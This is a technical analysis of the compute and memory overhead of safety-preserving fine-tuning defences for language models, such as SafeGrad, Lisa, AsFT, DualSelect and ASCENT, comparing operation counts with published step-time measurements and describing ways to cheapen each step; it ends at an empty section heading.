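The extra computation a safety gradient requires depends mostly on how much text each training step sends through the model, and how many times. Based on the number of passes, a second gradient should double the arithmetic in a step, and running a reference model should raise that doubled total by a quarter. Measured times are fairly close to both predictions.

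### Counting operations

For a model with N weights, a forward pass takes about 2N arithmetic operations per token, because each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition. A full backward pass takes about 4N. Half of these operations compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each layer's inputs, which is passed back to the layer below, and the other half compute the gradients of the weights. Fine-tuning all the weights therefore takes about 6N operations per token.

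LoRA training doesn't compute gradients for the frozen weights, so the backward pass takes only about 2N operations per token, which carry the gradient through the frozen layers to the LoRA matrices lower down. A LoRA step therefore takes about 4N operations per token. The table extends the count to steps that include a safety batch equal in length to the task batch.

| Training step | LoRA | Relative cost | All weights trained | Relative cost |
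|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task gradient only | 4N | 1 | 6N | 1 |
| Task gradient, with a KL penalty on the task batch | 6N | 1.5 | 8N | 1.33 |
| Task and safety gradients | 8N | 2 | 12N | 2 |
| The same, with a reference model run on the safety batch | 10N | 2.5 | 14N | 2.33 |

If the task batch has T tokens and the safety batch has S, the second gradient multiplies the compute for a LoRA step by 1 + S/T, or by 1 + 1.5S/T with a reference model. Safe answers often run to several sentences, so a safety batch can be much longer than a task batch of short film reviews with one-word labels. If it has three times as many tokens, the step takes 4 times as much compute as a step with the task gradient alone, or 5.5 times as much with a reference model.

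A weighted sum takes the same amount of computation, although it needs only one backward pass. Entesari and Fazlyab say that a variant of their safety filter that merges the two backward passes runs faster but does not reduce the amount of computation.

Projection adds almost no computation. Computing g · s and ‖s‖² and subtracting a multiple of s takes about six operations per trainable weight, once per step. In full fine-tuning, this is about as much work as training on one more token, and under LoRA it is far less. Yi and colleagues name projection as one source of SafeGrad's overhead, along with the reference model, but the arithmetic of projection can account for very little of that overhead.

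A more elaborate safety loss takes more compute. NeuronGuard runs each safety batch through the model twice, with and without the main safety neurons, and both runs need a backward pass. With equal task and safety batches, the total is 12N under LoRA, three times a plain step. Every 200 steps, NeuronGuard also runs 1,500 prompts through the model to find the safety neurons again. If task batches hold ten examples of similar length to these prompts, this adds an average of 0.4 of a plain step to each step. Gao and colleagues describe the running time as "on the same order of magnitude" as undefended training, which is compatible with a factor of three.

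These counts leave out the work of comparing tokens with each other in the attention layers, which is small for short texts. They also apply only if the trainer stores the intermediate results of the forward pass. Many trainers save memory by discarding most of these results and recomputing them during the backward pass, which adds about 2N to each batch. With this recomputation, two gradients under LoRA still take twice the compute of one, but with a reference model the ratio falls from 2.5 to 2.33.

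### Measured step times

Entesari and Fazlyab timed five methods on the film review task, using Qwen-3.5-4B with LoRA on one A100 GPU. They measured 25 steps after five warm-up steps.

| Method | Median step | 90th percentile | Memory | Examples per second | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 136.8 ms | 160.5 ms | 14.5 GB | 28.16 | 1.00 |
| Lisa | 138.6 ms | 153.3 ms | 14.8 GB | 28.30 | 1.00 |
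| Safety filter | 282.2 ms | 306.1 ms | 16.7 GB | 13.98 | 2.01 |
| SafeGrad | 334.7 ms | 371.5 ms | 26.1 GB | 11.83 | 2.38 |
| AsFT | 525.6 ms | 551.4 ms | 16.1 GB | 7.55 | 3.73 |

The paper describes the last column as normalised step time, but its values match the ratios of examples per second. The median step times give slightly higher ratios, at 2.06 for the safety filter, 2.45 for SafeGrad and 3.84 for AsFT.

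The safety filter takes almost exactly as long as the count predicts for two gradients. It also uses the reference model's loss on each safety example, but the trainer can compute this before training starts because it is one fixed number per example. SafeGrad's KL loss uses the reference model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary at every position, and SafeGrad recomputes them at each step. Its relative training time is 2.38, a little below the predicted 2.5.

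The stated batch size is ten, but multiplying examples per second by the median step time gives about four examples per step for every method. The comparison between methods still holds if they all used the same batch size. But a batch of ten would need more memory than a batch of four, and probably more time.

Such small batches leave the GPU mostly idle. Four film reviews with their prompts might come to 300 tokens, which need about 4.8 trillion operations under LoRA. An A100 peaks at 312 trillion operations per second, so the arithmetic would take about 15 ms of the 137 ms step. Much of the remaining time probably goes to fixed work, such as launching thousands of small operations one after another. A second forward and backward pass repeats that fixed work, which would keep the ratio near 2 even if the safety batch has several times as many tokens as the task batch. With larger batches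 or longer texts, the arithmetic takes up more of the step, and the relative length of the two batches matters more.

AsFT is the slowest method in the table, although it does not compute a safety gradient at each step. It adds a penalty on certain changes to the weights. The time needed to compute this penalty depends on the size of the weight matrices, not on the number of tokens, so it is a larger share of the total when steps are very short. *Defending Against Dormant Poisoning Attacks Across Language and Multimodal Agents* (2026) timed AsFT on Qwen2.5-3B at 2.87 seconds per step, only 5% slower than the 2.73 seconds for SafeDelta, which corrects the weights after training. The two studies used different GPUs and models, and perhaps different code, but AsFT clearly does not always take nearly four times as long as plain fine-tuning.

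The same paper's method, Lookahead Defense, evaluates safety examples at the current weights and again at the weights the next step would produce. It took 3.16 seconds per step, 16% more than SafeDelta. By the operation count, two safety evaluations can take this little time only if they process much less text than the task batch contains.

### KL penalties without a safety batch

A KL penalty can also be applied to the task data, which avoids the second batch but still requires the reference model. Bach and colleagues timed this while fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B with LoRA on the Dolly instruction dataset, using one H100 GPU.

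| Method | Time per pass over the data | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 14.4 min | 1.00 |
| O-LoRA | 14.8 min | 1.03 |
| KL penalty | 20.4 min | 1.42 |
| Gradient-based sample selection | 21.6 min | 1.50 |

The count predicts that the KL penalty makes a step take 1.5 times as long, because the reference model adds a forward pass of 2N to a step of 4N. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* reports 1.60 times the step time on Llama-3.1-8B. Its method concentrates the penalty on safety tokens, but this does not avoid the reference model's forward pass, because the model has to process the whole text to give probabilities for any part of it.

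O-LoRA keeps the LoRA updates for each new task perpendicular to those for earlier tasks. The overhead is only 3%, which supports the expectation that geometric operations on LoRA matrices add little.

Bach and colleagues' sample selection method needs neither a safety set nor a reference model. It computes the loss of every example in a batch, discards about a third of them as too easy or too unusual, computes a separate gradient for each of the rest, and trains on the fifth of the batch whose gradient norms are closest to the median. If all examples are equally long, this takes between 4.2N and 5.5N operations per token of the original batch, depending on whether the trainer can reuse the first forward pass. A step should therefore take 1.04 to 1.38 times as long as a plain step. The measured ratio is 1.5, probably because the method computes the gradients one example at a time, which uses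 a GPU inefficiently.

The options with lower overhead are not equally useful. Over a sequence of four tasks, the KL penalty reduced the average attack success rate on Qwen2.5-7B from 36.7% to only 33.5%, while O-LoRA reduced it to 16.5% and sample selection to 10.2%. The rates varied widely between the four stages, but a 42% overhead for a KL penalty on harmless task data looks hard to justify.

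### Memory

In a LoRA run, the frozen weights take up much of the memory. Four billion weights at two bytes each need 8 GB, more than half of the 14.5 GB that Entesari and Fazlyab measured for plain fine-tuning. A second gradient for ten million trainable parameters, at four bytes each, needs only 40 MB.

The safety filter nevertheless used 2.2 GB more than plain fine-tuning, probably because the safety texts are longer than the film reviews. The backward pass needs the intermediate results of the forward pass, which take up memory in proportion to the number of tokens. The trainer can discard the task batch's results before it starts on the safety batch, so peak memory depends on the larger batch, not the sum of the two.

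SafeGrad used 11.6 GB more memory than plain fine-tuning. The second copy of the model takes up about 8 GB of this. The KL loss probably accounts for some of the rest, because it uses both models' probabilities for every token in the vocabulary at each position. For 1,000 positions and a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, a table of one model's probabilities takes 0.6 GB at four bytes per entry, and computing the loss and its gradient requires several tables of this size.

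*Few Tokens, Big Leverage* reports a similar pattern, with memory on the 8-billion-parameter Llama model rising from 18.7 to 34.0 GB, a factor of 1.82. The 15.3 GB increase is close to the 16 GB a second copy of the weights would need.

Time and memory requirements can differ even more in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. Qwen3-30B-A3B has about 30 billion weights but uses about 3 billion per token. Running it as a reference model takes about as much arithmetic as running an ordinary 3-billion-parameter model, but a second copy takes 60 GB of memory.

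Computing the reference model's outputs is fairly quick if the trainer does it only once. In *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples* (2026), processing about 8,000 GSM8K examples with Qwen2.5-7B took 52 seconds on four H200 GPUs. SafeGrad's overhead comes from repeating this computation at every step and keeping the reference model in memory throughout training.

### Why Lisa looks free in one study and costly in another

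Yi and colleagues measured resource use in gigabyte-hours, the memory a run uses multiplied by how long it takes. They trained Gemma-3-4B for 1,000 steps on film reviews at a poison ratio of 20%. To allow a comparison, the last column multiplies Entesari and Fazlyab's figures for relative time and relative memory.

| Method | GB-hours | Relative cost | Harmful score | Task accuracy | Relative cost on Qwen-3.5-4B |
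|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 7.32 | 1.00 | 54.1% | 94.4% | 1.00 |
| SafeGrad with cross-entropy | 14.43 | 1.97 | 11.7% | 93.7% | not tested |
| Lisa | 18.31 | 2.50 | 43.3% | 93.9% | 1.02 |
| SafeGrad with KL | 27.71 | 3.79 | 4.4% | 93.5% | 4.29 |

The two studies roughly agree about SafeGrad. With cross-entropy, it takes twice the time and needs little extra memory, so relative time multiplied by relative memory is about 2. With KL, the reference model adds both time and memory, and the product rises to about 4. But for Lisa, one study found a product of 2.5 and the other found almost no increase.

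Each of Lisa's steps uses only one kind of data, so Lisa adds only the pull towards earlier weights and a stored copy of those weights. Huang and colleagues found that it raised the time for 1,000 steps from 115.5 to 125.1 seconds and memory from 48.0 to 51.1 GB, a 15% increase in gigabyte-hours. Alternation without the pull took 119.2 seconds and used 50.9 GB. On Qwen2.5-3B, *Defending Against Dormant Poisoning Attacks Across Language and Multimodal Agents* found that Lisa took no more time per step than SafeDelta but used 24% more memory.

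Total training time depends on the number of steps as well as the time per step. Lisa's default schedule alternates 100 safety steps with 900 task steps, so a run of 1,000 steps contains 10% less task training than a plain run of the same length. Completing 1,000 task steps would also require 111 safety steps, making the run 11% longer. With an equal split, it would require 1,000 safety steps and take twice as long. Entesari and Fazlyab timed 25 steps, which is too few to measure this effect. On the default schedule, those would be either all safety steps or all task steps.

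Extra steps are therefore the most likely reason for the high figure from Yi and colleagues, although they do not report Lisa's schedule. The default schedule would give a relative cost of about 1.3, even with the 15% overhead. An equal split with 1,000 task steps would give 2.3, or about 2.5 if Lisa used 24% more memory but took no extra time per step. An inefficient implementation could also have raised the figure. If Yi and colleagues used an equal split, a shortage of safety steps would not explain Lisa's weak protection in their tests.

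*Q-realign* (2026) also measured whole runs and found a substantial increase in GPU time. Its figures imply that Lisa added 2.2 GPU-hours to fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model and 3.1 GPU-hours to fine-tuning a 9-billion-parameter model.

Much of Lisa's saving on the default schedule comes from using less safety data. In a run of 2,000 steps with batches of ten, Lisa processes 2,000 safety examples, counting repeats, while the safety filter processes 20,000. A fair test of whether alternation is more efficient would give both methods the same number of safety tokens, but none of these comparisons did.

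The cross-entropy version of SafeGrad looks like the best value in this test. It added 7.1 GB-hours and cut the harmful score by 42 points. Switching to KL added another 13.3 GB-hours and cut the score by another 7 points. Yi and colleagues recommend the cross-entropy version when computing resources are tight. GB-hours can be a misleading measure of price, though, because someone who rents a whole GPU pays the same whether a run uses 15 GB or 26 GB. If the job fits on the GPU either way, the relative cost of the KL version is closer to 2.5 than to 3.8. If the second model forces the job onto another GPU, the price can double again.

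### Full fine-tuning and several GPUs

When the trainer updates all the weights, a separate safety gradient is no longer small. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the weights and the task gradient take 16 GB each at two bytes per number, and AdamW's two running averages take 64 GB at four bytes. Many trainers also keep a four-byte copy of the weights for precise updates, which adds 32 GB and brings the total to 128 GB before any intermediate results. Storing the safety gradient separately raises the total to 144 GB, and a reference model raises it to 160 GB, which would fill two 80 GB GPUs and leave no room for the batches.

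A weighted sum avoids this extra storage, but projection and the safety filter need both gradients in memory at once. They also rule out the common memory-saving method of updating each layer as soon as its gradient is ready and then discarding the gradient. Projection needs g · s for the whole model before it can update any layer.

Training on several GPUs adds communication. In the simplest arrangement, each GPU holds a full copy of the model, processes part of the batch and then averages its gradient with those of the other GPUs. A weighted sum needs one average per step, but projection needs two, because the GPUs must average g and s separately before computing their inner product for the full batch. If each GPU projected its own gradients first, some might remove a conflict absent from the full batch, while others might miss one present in it. The second average involves only tens of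 megabytes per step under LoRA, but another 16 GB in full fine-tuning of the 8-billion-parameter model, which can take a noticeable time to send over a slow network.

Larger models often don't fit on one GPU, so trainers divide the weights, gradients and running averages among several. Each GPU must fetch the missing weights from the others during every forward and backward pass. A separate safety batch requires the same transfers again, and a reference model divided among GPUs adds its own. To compute the inner product of g and s, each GPU computes the inner product of its own parts, and the GPUs exchange only a few numbers to add up the results.

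Extra GPUs can also avoid most of the delay. The two gradients use the same weights and don't depend on each other, so half of the GPUs can compute the task gradient while the other half compute the safety gradient. The step then takes little longer than one with only the task gradient, but it uses twice as many GPUs, so the bill still roughly doubles.

### Costs per job and costs paid once

For small jobs, these ratios amount to a few extra minutes. At the median step times on Qwen-3.5-4B, a run of 2,000 steps takes 4.6 minutes with plain fine-tuning, 9.4 with the safety filter and 11.2 with SafeGrad. The extra time matters more to a provider that runs thousands of jobs, or to anyone whose training runs last for days.

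Some defences do the extra computation during the provider's own safety training, before any customer uploads data. The method in *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) needs about four forward and backward passes per step instead of one, but only at that stage. Customers' fine-tuning jobs need no extra time or memory.

*Antibody* (2026) does some of its work before fine-tuning and some during it. On Llama-2-7B, the initial safety training took 5.81 hours and 64.6 GB of memory. Each fine-tuning job then took 0.20 hours longer than a plain one and needed 2.4 GB more memory. The provider can use one safety training run for all the jobs that start from the same model, but has to repeat it whenever it releases a new model.

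The time needed to repair a model after fine-tuning does not grow with the length of the training run. *Q-realign* restores safety while compressing the finished model, which takes 1.4 GPU-hours for a 7-billion-parameter model. The safety filter adds 145 ms per step on Qwen-3.5-4B, so it would add the same amount of time after about 35,000 steps, or perhaps 20,000 on a 7-billion-parameter model. In a typical experiment of one or two thousand steps, computing the second gradient at every step takes much less time than this kind of repair.

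## Making each step cheaper

Adding a safety gradient roughly doubles the computation in a training step, and adding a reference model as well raises it to about two and a half times that of a plain step. A trainer can avoid some of this extra computation by changing the step itself. Of the methods below, only choosing more informative safety examples has published measurements of both time and safety. The others lack at least one of these measurements, and the estimates for them rely on the operation counts for LoRA.

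### One backward pass with a weight that adapts

Projection and the safety filter need g and s separately, because the size of their correction depends on g · s. A weighted sum needs only one backward pass, but a fixed weight cannot respond to damage. Primal-dual training keeps the single pass and changes the weight between steps. It can use the same limit as the safety filter, c(θ) ≤ 0, and it alternates two updates:

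θ ← θ − η∇(L_task(θ) + ρc(θ)),

ρ ← max(0, ρ + γc(θ)).

In optimisation theory, θ is the primal variable and ρ is the dual variable. While the model exceeds the limit, c is positive and ρ grows at a rate set by γ. Otherwise ρ shrinks, and once it reaches zero, the trainer takes ordinary task steps. Because ρ is known before the step begins, the trainer can add the two losses and run one backward pass.

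*Constrained Entropic Unlearning* (Entesari, Hatami and colleagues, 2025) develops this version to make a model forget selected data while keeping its loss on other data below a limit. It argues that a fixed weight keeps pushing down a loss that is already low enough, which interferes with the main objective. The same argument applies to fine-tuning a model that starts out safe.

The drawback is that the weight lags behind changes in c. In the earlier example with g = (3, −4) and s = (1, 2), keeping c from rising requires a weight of 1, which the safety filter applies at once when c is zero. With γ = 0.1 and c steady at 0.05, primal-dual training takes 200 steps to raise the weight from zero to 1. The weight can also stay high for too long. A single batch with an average degradation of 1 nat is enough to produce a weight of 1, but at the filter's published settings c can never fall below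 −0.05, so the weight then takes at least 200 steps to return to zero.

Entesari and Fazlyab compared the two methods on Qwen-3.5-4B.

| Task | Harmful score, filter | Harmful score, primal-dual | Task accuracy, filter | Task accuracy, primal-dual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 32.4% | 34.6% | 93.0% | 93.5% |
| GSM8K | 30.3% | 38.0% | 14.0% | 15.5% |
| SST-2 | 31.7% | 31.1% | 94.0% | 94.0% |

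The differences on AG News and SST-2 are about as large as the variation between seeds in the paper's main experiments, and this comparison has no error bars. The gap on GSM8K is larger, but neither model learned the task. Both scored below the safety-trained model's 17% accuracy before fine-tuning, while undefended fine-tuning reached at least 63%. The table gives little reason to prefer the filter on the two easy tasks, and it does not show which method would be safer at a useful level of mathematical ability.

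Entesari and Fazlyab expect the primal-dual version to run about as fast as ordinary regularisation, but they report no step times. Merging the passes could remove much of the delay on small batches, where most of the step time goes to work that doesn't depend on batch size. On large batches it would save little time, because the amount of arithmetic stays the same.

Merging also uses more memory, because the trainer has to hold the intermediate results of both batches at once. Padding can waste computation as well. If four film reviews of 75 tokens each share a batch with four safety examples of 300 tokens each, padding every text to the same length raises the total from 1,500 tokens to 2,400. Packing several short texts into one row avoids this.

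### A reference model without a second copy

Under LoRA, the frozen weights are the reference model, so a forward pass with the LoRA matrices switched off gives exactly the reference model's outputs. For SafeGrad on Qwen-3.5-4B, this would save the 8 GB taken up by the second copy of the model. If the step time stayed the same, SafeGrad's relative use of gigabyte-hours would fall from 4.3 to about 3.

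Switching off the adapters works only if the frozen weights contain the safety training. Entesari and Fazlyab ran their extra round of safety training with LoRA and then merged the result into the base weights. If they had left it as a separate adapter, switching off every adapter would have removed the safety training too. The method also can't be used when fine-tuning updates all the weights.

Switching off the adapter saves memory but no time, because the reference pass must still run. Storing the reference outputs before training removes that pass as well. By the operation count, this reduces the computation per step from 2.5 to 2 times that of a plain step. The safety filter already does this in effect, since it needs only one stored number per safety example.

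A KL loss needs a whole probability distribution at every position, which takes far more space. For 100 safety examples of 100 tokens each and a vocabulary of 150,000, the distributions take 3 GB at two bytes per entry. For the 5,000 examples that Entesari and Fazlyab use, they would take 150 GB. There are two ways to shrink them:

- The trainer can store the final layer's activations and recompute the probabilities from them. With 2,560 numbers per position, 100 examples take about 50 MB. The recomputation costs roughly a tenth of a forward pass and gives the same result, provided that fine-tuning leaves the output matrix alone.
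- It can store only the 100 most likely tokens at each position and lump the others together, which takes about 6 MB. The resulting KL divergence is never larger than the true one, but it misses changes among the unlikely tokens.

In either case the safety examples must stay fixed, so the trainer cannot reword prompts or generate new answers during the run. No test of SafeGrad measured these savings.

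### Fewer and shorter safety examples

The amount of computation at each step depends on the size of the safety batch, the handful of examples that the trainer draws from the safety set, so shrinking the set doesn't reduce it if the batch stays the same size. A small set does save the work of writing and checking examples, and it makes storing reference outputs practical. With the KL loss, SafeGrad protected refusals about as well with a set of 10 or 20 examples as with 200, and Yi and colleagues found that task accuracy stayed between 93.6% and 94.0%.

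Cutting the safety batch from ten examples to two would save much more. If safety and task examples are equally long, the compute per step falls from 2 to 1.2 times that of a step that uses only the task gradient. If the safety examples are three times as long, it falls from 4 to 1.6 times.

A smaller safety batch gives a noisier safety gradient. Suppose the noise in one example's gradient has v times the squared length of the true safety gradient. In a batch of n examples, the true gradient then accounts for 1/(1 + v/n) of the expected squared length, and projection removes about that share of the task gradient's conflict with the true safety gradient. Going from ten examples to two lowers the share from 91% to 67% if v is 1, and from 10% to 2% if v is 90. *Safety at One Shot* found that one safety example gives nearly the same gradient as a whole batch, which supports the lower value of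 v, but neither Yi and colleagues nor Entesari and Fazlyab tested smaller safety batches.

Smaller batches weaken the safety filter more, because it is meant to catch rare damage. If 5% of the safety set has degraded, cutting the batch from ten examples to two raises the share of batches with no damaged examples from 60% to 90%.

Another option is to shorten the safe answers. If a prompt has 30 tokens and its answer has 100, keeping only the first 20 tokens of the answer removes 62% of the text. This makes some sense because the refusal usually appears in the first few words of the answer. However, a model trained this way could learn to open with a refusal and then answer the request anyway, and the loss on the shortened answers would not reflect this.

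### Choosing the safety examples

A small batch loses less if its examples are the ones that matter most. DualSelect, from Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Two to Tango*, chooses them by their gradients. At the start of each pass over the task data, it gives every safety example j in a large pool the score

ℓⱼ − m cos(sⱼ, g),

where ℓⱼ is the example's loss, sⱼ its gradient, g a recent average task gradient and m a constant. The score is high if the model has become unlikely to give the safe answer, or if learning the task pushes against it. DualSelect averages the gradients of the top tenth into one safety gradient. It then drops the task examples that fit worst with this gradient, keeping about 90% of the answer tokens, and adds 0.2 times the safety gradient to each task update.

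Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on 90,000 ordinary instructions mixed with 22,000 potentially unsafe conversations. Their safety score is the share of comparisons in which a judge model preferred the new model's answer to that of a plainly fine-tuned one, so 50% means no improvement. The rows of the table differ only in the choice of safety examples.

| How the safety examples were chosen | Safety score | Relative training time |
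|---|---|---|
| At random, once | 80.8% | 1.11 |
| At random, again for each pass | 81.7% | 1.18 |
| Highest loss, once | 82.9% | 1.15 |
| Highest loss and average conflict, once | 84.5% | 1.24 |
| DualSelect | 88.0% | 1.34 |

Choosing safety examples by current conflict scored six to seven points higher than choosing them at random, and took extra time equal to about a fifth of a plain run. The ablations suggest the choice matters even more. Filtering the task data without adding any safety gradient scored 82.4%, slightly above the runs with random safety examples. So in this test, adding a safety gradient from random examples to the filtering didn't help, while adding one from chosen examples gained 5.6 points. DualSelect lowered the attack success rate from 52.8% under plain fine-tuning to 15.8%.

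DualSelect's relative time of 1.34 is the sum of 0.44 for scoring and 0.90 for training on the reduced data. The total is this low partly because DualSelect computes its safety gradient only once per pass. Reselecting data more often raised the time to 1.82 without improving safety.

Even so, 0.44 is lower than expected from the operation count. Scoring every task example by its gradient takes a forward and a backward pass, as much computation as plain training, and the published algorithm then runs another backward pass for the update. Scoring could only take so little time if it used a faster approximation to the gradients.

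Choosing safety examples is also worthwhile only if the pool is small compared with the task data. In Entesari and Fazlyab's experiments, one pass over 1,000 task examples uses 1,000 safety examples, drawn from a pool of 5,000. Scoring the whole pool before each pass would take about five times as much computation as the safety gradients for that pass. For a job of that size, a trainer would do better to score the pool once, or to score a random part of it.

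### Inner products without separate gradients

Projection uses the numbers g · s and ‖s‖² to choose a weight, then takes a weighted sum of the two gradients. A trainer can compute the two numbers without storing g and s separately. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) calls this technique a ghost dot product and uses it to estimate how much each training example helps a model.

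In a linear layer, one token's contribution to the gradient is the product of two vectors: the layer's input a, and the error δ, which is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. The inner product of two such contributions is

(a₁ · a₂)(δ₁ · δ₂).

For example, a task token might have input (1, 2) and error (3, 1) at some layer, and a safety token might have input (2, 1) and error (1, −4). The inner product is 4 for the inputs and −1 for the errors, so the inner product of the two gradients is 4 × (−1) = −4. Writing out both gradients as 2 by 2 matrices, multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results gives the same answer. For a 4,096 by 4,096 layer, using the inputs and errors takes about 8,000 multiplications, while using the full matrices takes millions. For whole texts, the trainer adds up this product over every pair of a task token and a safety token, and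 then over the layers.

The forward and backward passes already produce these inputs and errors. A trainer could therefore run both batches together, compute the inner products, calculate the weight and form the final gradient from the stored inputs and errors. This would give the same result as two separate passes. Wang and colleagues found that training a small GPT-2 model with ghost dot products took almost the same time as ordinary training and was more than 30 times faster than computing each example's gradient separately. They did not use the products to protect safety, and they note that the technique does not carry over directly to Adam. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (2026) addresses that problem.

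*Jacobian Descent for Multi-Objective Optimization* (2024) proposes the same kind of saving for any method whose weights depend only on the inner products between gradients. With two losses, there are three inner products, ‖g‖², g · s and ‖s‖², which are enough to compute the weights for projection and MGDA. The safety filter also needs c.

The ghost method does not remove the arithmetic of the safety batch, so it mainly saves memory and fixed work. In full fine-tuning of an 8-billion-parameter model, it avoids storing a second gradient of 16 GB, although the trainer has to keep the inputs and errors for longer. The method's work for one text grows with the square of the text's length, while the work of forming the gradient grows only in proportion to the length, according to the counts in *Differentially Private Optimization on Large Model at Small Cost* (2022). For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix,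 the ghost method takes less work up to about 2,000 tokens. For a thin LoRA matrix of rank 8, it takes less work only up to 8 tokens, so it has little use under LoRA, and it is better to compute the gradient directly.

Projecting layer by layer would reduce the memory further. A trainer could correct each layer's task gradient against that layer's safety gradient and then discard both. *Dr. Post-Training* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar method to select data. For each layer separately, it picks the training examples whose gradients best match the gradient of a small target set. It does this in one forward and backward pass and releases intermediate results early.

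Layerwise projection still prevents a first-order rise in the safety loss, because the total inner product is the sum of the layers' inner products, and none of these is negative after projection. But it reduces progress on the task more than ordinary projection does. If one layer has an inner product of −3 and another has +5, the total is +2, so ordinary projection leaves the task gradient unchanged, while layerwise projection corrects the first layer.

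The inner products take even less compute if the trainer already has a safety gradient, as DualSelect does for most of a pass. *In-Loop Meta-Learning with Gradient-Alignment Reward* (2021) shows how to compare each example's gradient with a known one using little more compute than a forward pass. Under LoRA, the known gradient covers only the thin matrices, so the comparison would add almost no compute to the ordinary task step.

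Restricting the safety gradient to the upper layers is the only variant here that reduces the arithmetic, because the safety backward pass can stop early. If the gradient covers the top quarter of the layers, a LoRA step takes about 1.6 times the compute of a plain one, instead of 2 times. Conflict between the two gradients in the lower layers then goes uncorrected. How much this matters depends on which layers the model's refusals are vulnerable in, which the trainer would have to measure first.

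### Skipping the backward pass

Computing the loss on the safety batch takes only a forward pass. If that loss shows no damage to safety, the trainer can sometimes skip the backward pass without changing the result.

At its published settings, the safety filter computes the safety gradient from only the examples that have degraded, so the rest don't need a backward pass. If half have degraded, a LoRA step takes 1.75 times the compute of a plain one, down from 2 times. If none have, it takes 1.5 times, which is the minimum because every example still needs a forward pass.

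The trainer can also skip the safety backward pass for damaged batches that are well within the limit, because the filter does not change the task gradient until c is very close to zero. In the earlier example, with gradient lengths of 1 and 10, one step would raise c by only 0.0001 to first order even if the gradients were directly opposed, so no batch with c below −0.0001 needs a correction. Since c starts at −0.05, the trainer can skip the pass for nearly every batch that meets the limit. It cannot know the safety gradient's length, ‖s‖, without the backward pass, but it can use a cautious estimate from earlier steps.

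How much time skipping the safety backward pass saves depends on how often the constraint is active. Entesari and Fazlyab say that it is slack for most of training on SST-2 and AG News, so most steps on those tasks could probably skip the pass. On GSM8K the constraint is active, so skipping would save less time. They did not try skipping, and they do not report how often the filter intervened.

Primal-dual training can also skip the safety gradient whenever ρ is zero, because the safety loss then has no influence on the update. The trainer needs only the value of the loss to decide whether to raise ρ.

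Skipping the safety gradient when the KL loss is low would change how SafeGrad works. A low KL loss means that the safety gradient is short, but projection depends only on its direction, so a short gradient removes just as much of the task gradient as a long one. If the trainer skips every batch with a KL loss below some threshold, the model can drift freely until it reaches that threshold. SafeGrad then works more like the safety filter, with the threshold as its limit.

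### Which savings combine

Some of these savings can be combined. The table starts from SafeGrad with a KL loss, LoRA, and safety examples the same length as the task examples, then applies the changes cumulatively. All figures come from the operation count.

| Change | Cost relative to a plain step |
|---|---|
| SafeGrad with a reference model | 2.5 |
| Stored reference outputs | 2.0 |
| Two safety examples per step instead of ten | 1.2 |
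| Safety texts cut from 130 tokens to 50 | 1.08 |

Some ways to reduce the computation per step interfere with each other. A forward-pass check on two safety examples misses most rare damage, so using the check to skip backward passes requires a fairly large safety batch. Choosing examples by their gradients requires the backward passes that the check was supposed to avoid.

Wall-clock time will also fall by less than the table suggests when the batches are small, because a separate pass over two safety examples would repeat nearly all of the fixed work. Getting close to 1.2 requires putting the safety examples in the same pass as the task examples. This is simple with a weighted sum or primal-dual training, but projection needs custom code to do it.

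## Computing the safety gradient less often, or once before training

A trainer can also save time by computing the safety gradient only now and then and reusing it in between. If one safety gradient costs as much as c ordinary task steps, and the trainer refreshes it every K steps, the average cost of a step relative to plain fine-tuning is

1 + c/K.

At a refresh interval of K = 16, this comes to 1.06 for c = 1 and 1.63 for c = 10. Small values of K already give most of the saving. Refreshing every 4 steps removes 75% of the safety gradient's computation, every 16 steps 94%, and every 24 steps 96%.

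OGPSA, which Sun and colleagues designed to protect general abilities during safety training, recomputes its reference gradients only once every K steps. Each refresh computes one gradient per reference set, so c is about 2 with two sets, and K = 5 would take 1.4 times the compute of training on safety data alone. The measured time was 1.6 times that of training on safety data alone, though the timed run may have used a different interval.

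A stored safety gradient becomes less accurate as the weights change. Reusing it therefore saves more computation when the safety gradient changes direction slowly.

### How ASCENT uses an occasional safety gradient

ASCENT, from Qi and colleagues, is the most detailed test of recomputing the safety gradient periodically. It is designed to make the model safer than it was before fine-tuning, so it uses the safety gradient both to limit the damage from task training and to take small training steps toward greater safety.

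ASCENT has the model write its own answers to 50 harmful prompts instead of comparing it with prescribed refusals. A second model, Llama-Guard-3-8B, scores each answer by estimating the probability that it is safe. The trainer cannot differentiate this score directly through an answer made of separate tokens, so ASCENT treats each token as a set of weights over the vocabulary. It computes how the score would change if those weights shifted slightly, then backpropagates the result through the model that wrote the answer. This gives a matrix J, the gradient of the safety score, for each weight matrix W. J points towards safer answers, unlike the safety gradient s in earlier sections, which points towards a higher safety loss.

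A singular value decomposition then splits J into simple parts,

J = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …,

where the u and v vectors have length 1 and the numbers σ, in falling order, give the size of each part. ASCENT keeps the 32 largest. Qi and colleagues prove that, among all changes to W with rank 32 or less and a given length, the one built from these parts raises the safety score most, to first order. At every refresh, ASCENT makes such a change, with length 0.02 in each matrix. The paper calls this step calibration.

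The model then trains on the task with LoRA for 16 steps. ASCENT takes the total change ΔW from those steps and computes, for each of the 32 parts,

aᵢ = uᵢᵀ ΔW vᵢ.

If aᵢ is positive, the task training has moved the model towards safer answers along that part, and ASCENT leaves aᵢ unchanged. If aᵢ is negative, ASCENT divides it by 1 + λwᵢ², where wᵢ is σᵢ divided by the combined length of all 32 parts, and λ is 1 in the experiments. ASCENT then merges the corrected change into the weights and starts a new LoRA adapter. AdamW's rescaling happens before this correction, so it cannot reintroduce what ASCENT removes.

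This damping is weak at the published settings. The 32 values of wᵢ² add up to 1, so if one part dominates, ASCENT halves that part's negative coefficient, and if all the parts are equally large, it reduces each negative coefficient by only 3%. SafeGrad removes all of the measured conflict. The calibration steps probably have to make up for much of the damage that the damping doesn't prevent. In the paper's ablation, however, adding the damping lowered attack success by another seven points, which is more than such a small correction would suggest.

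### How long a safety gradient stays useful

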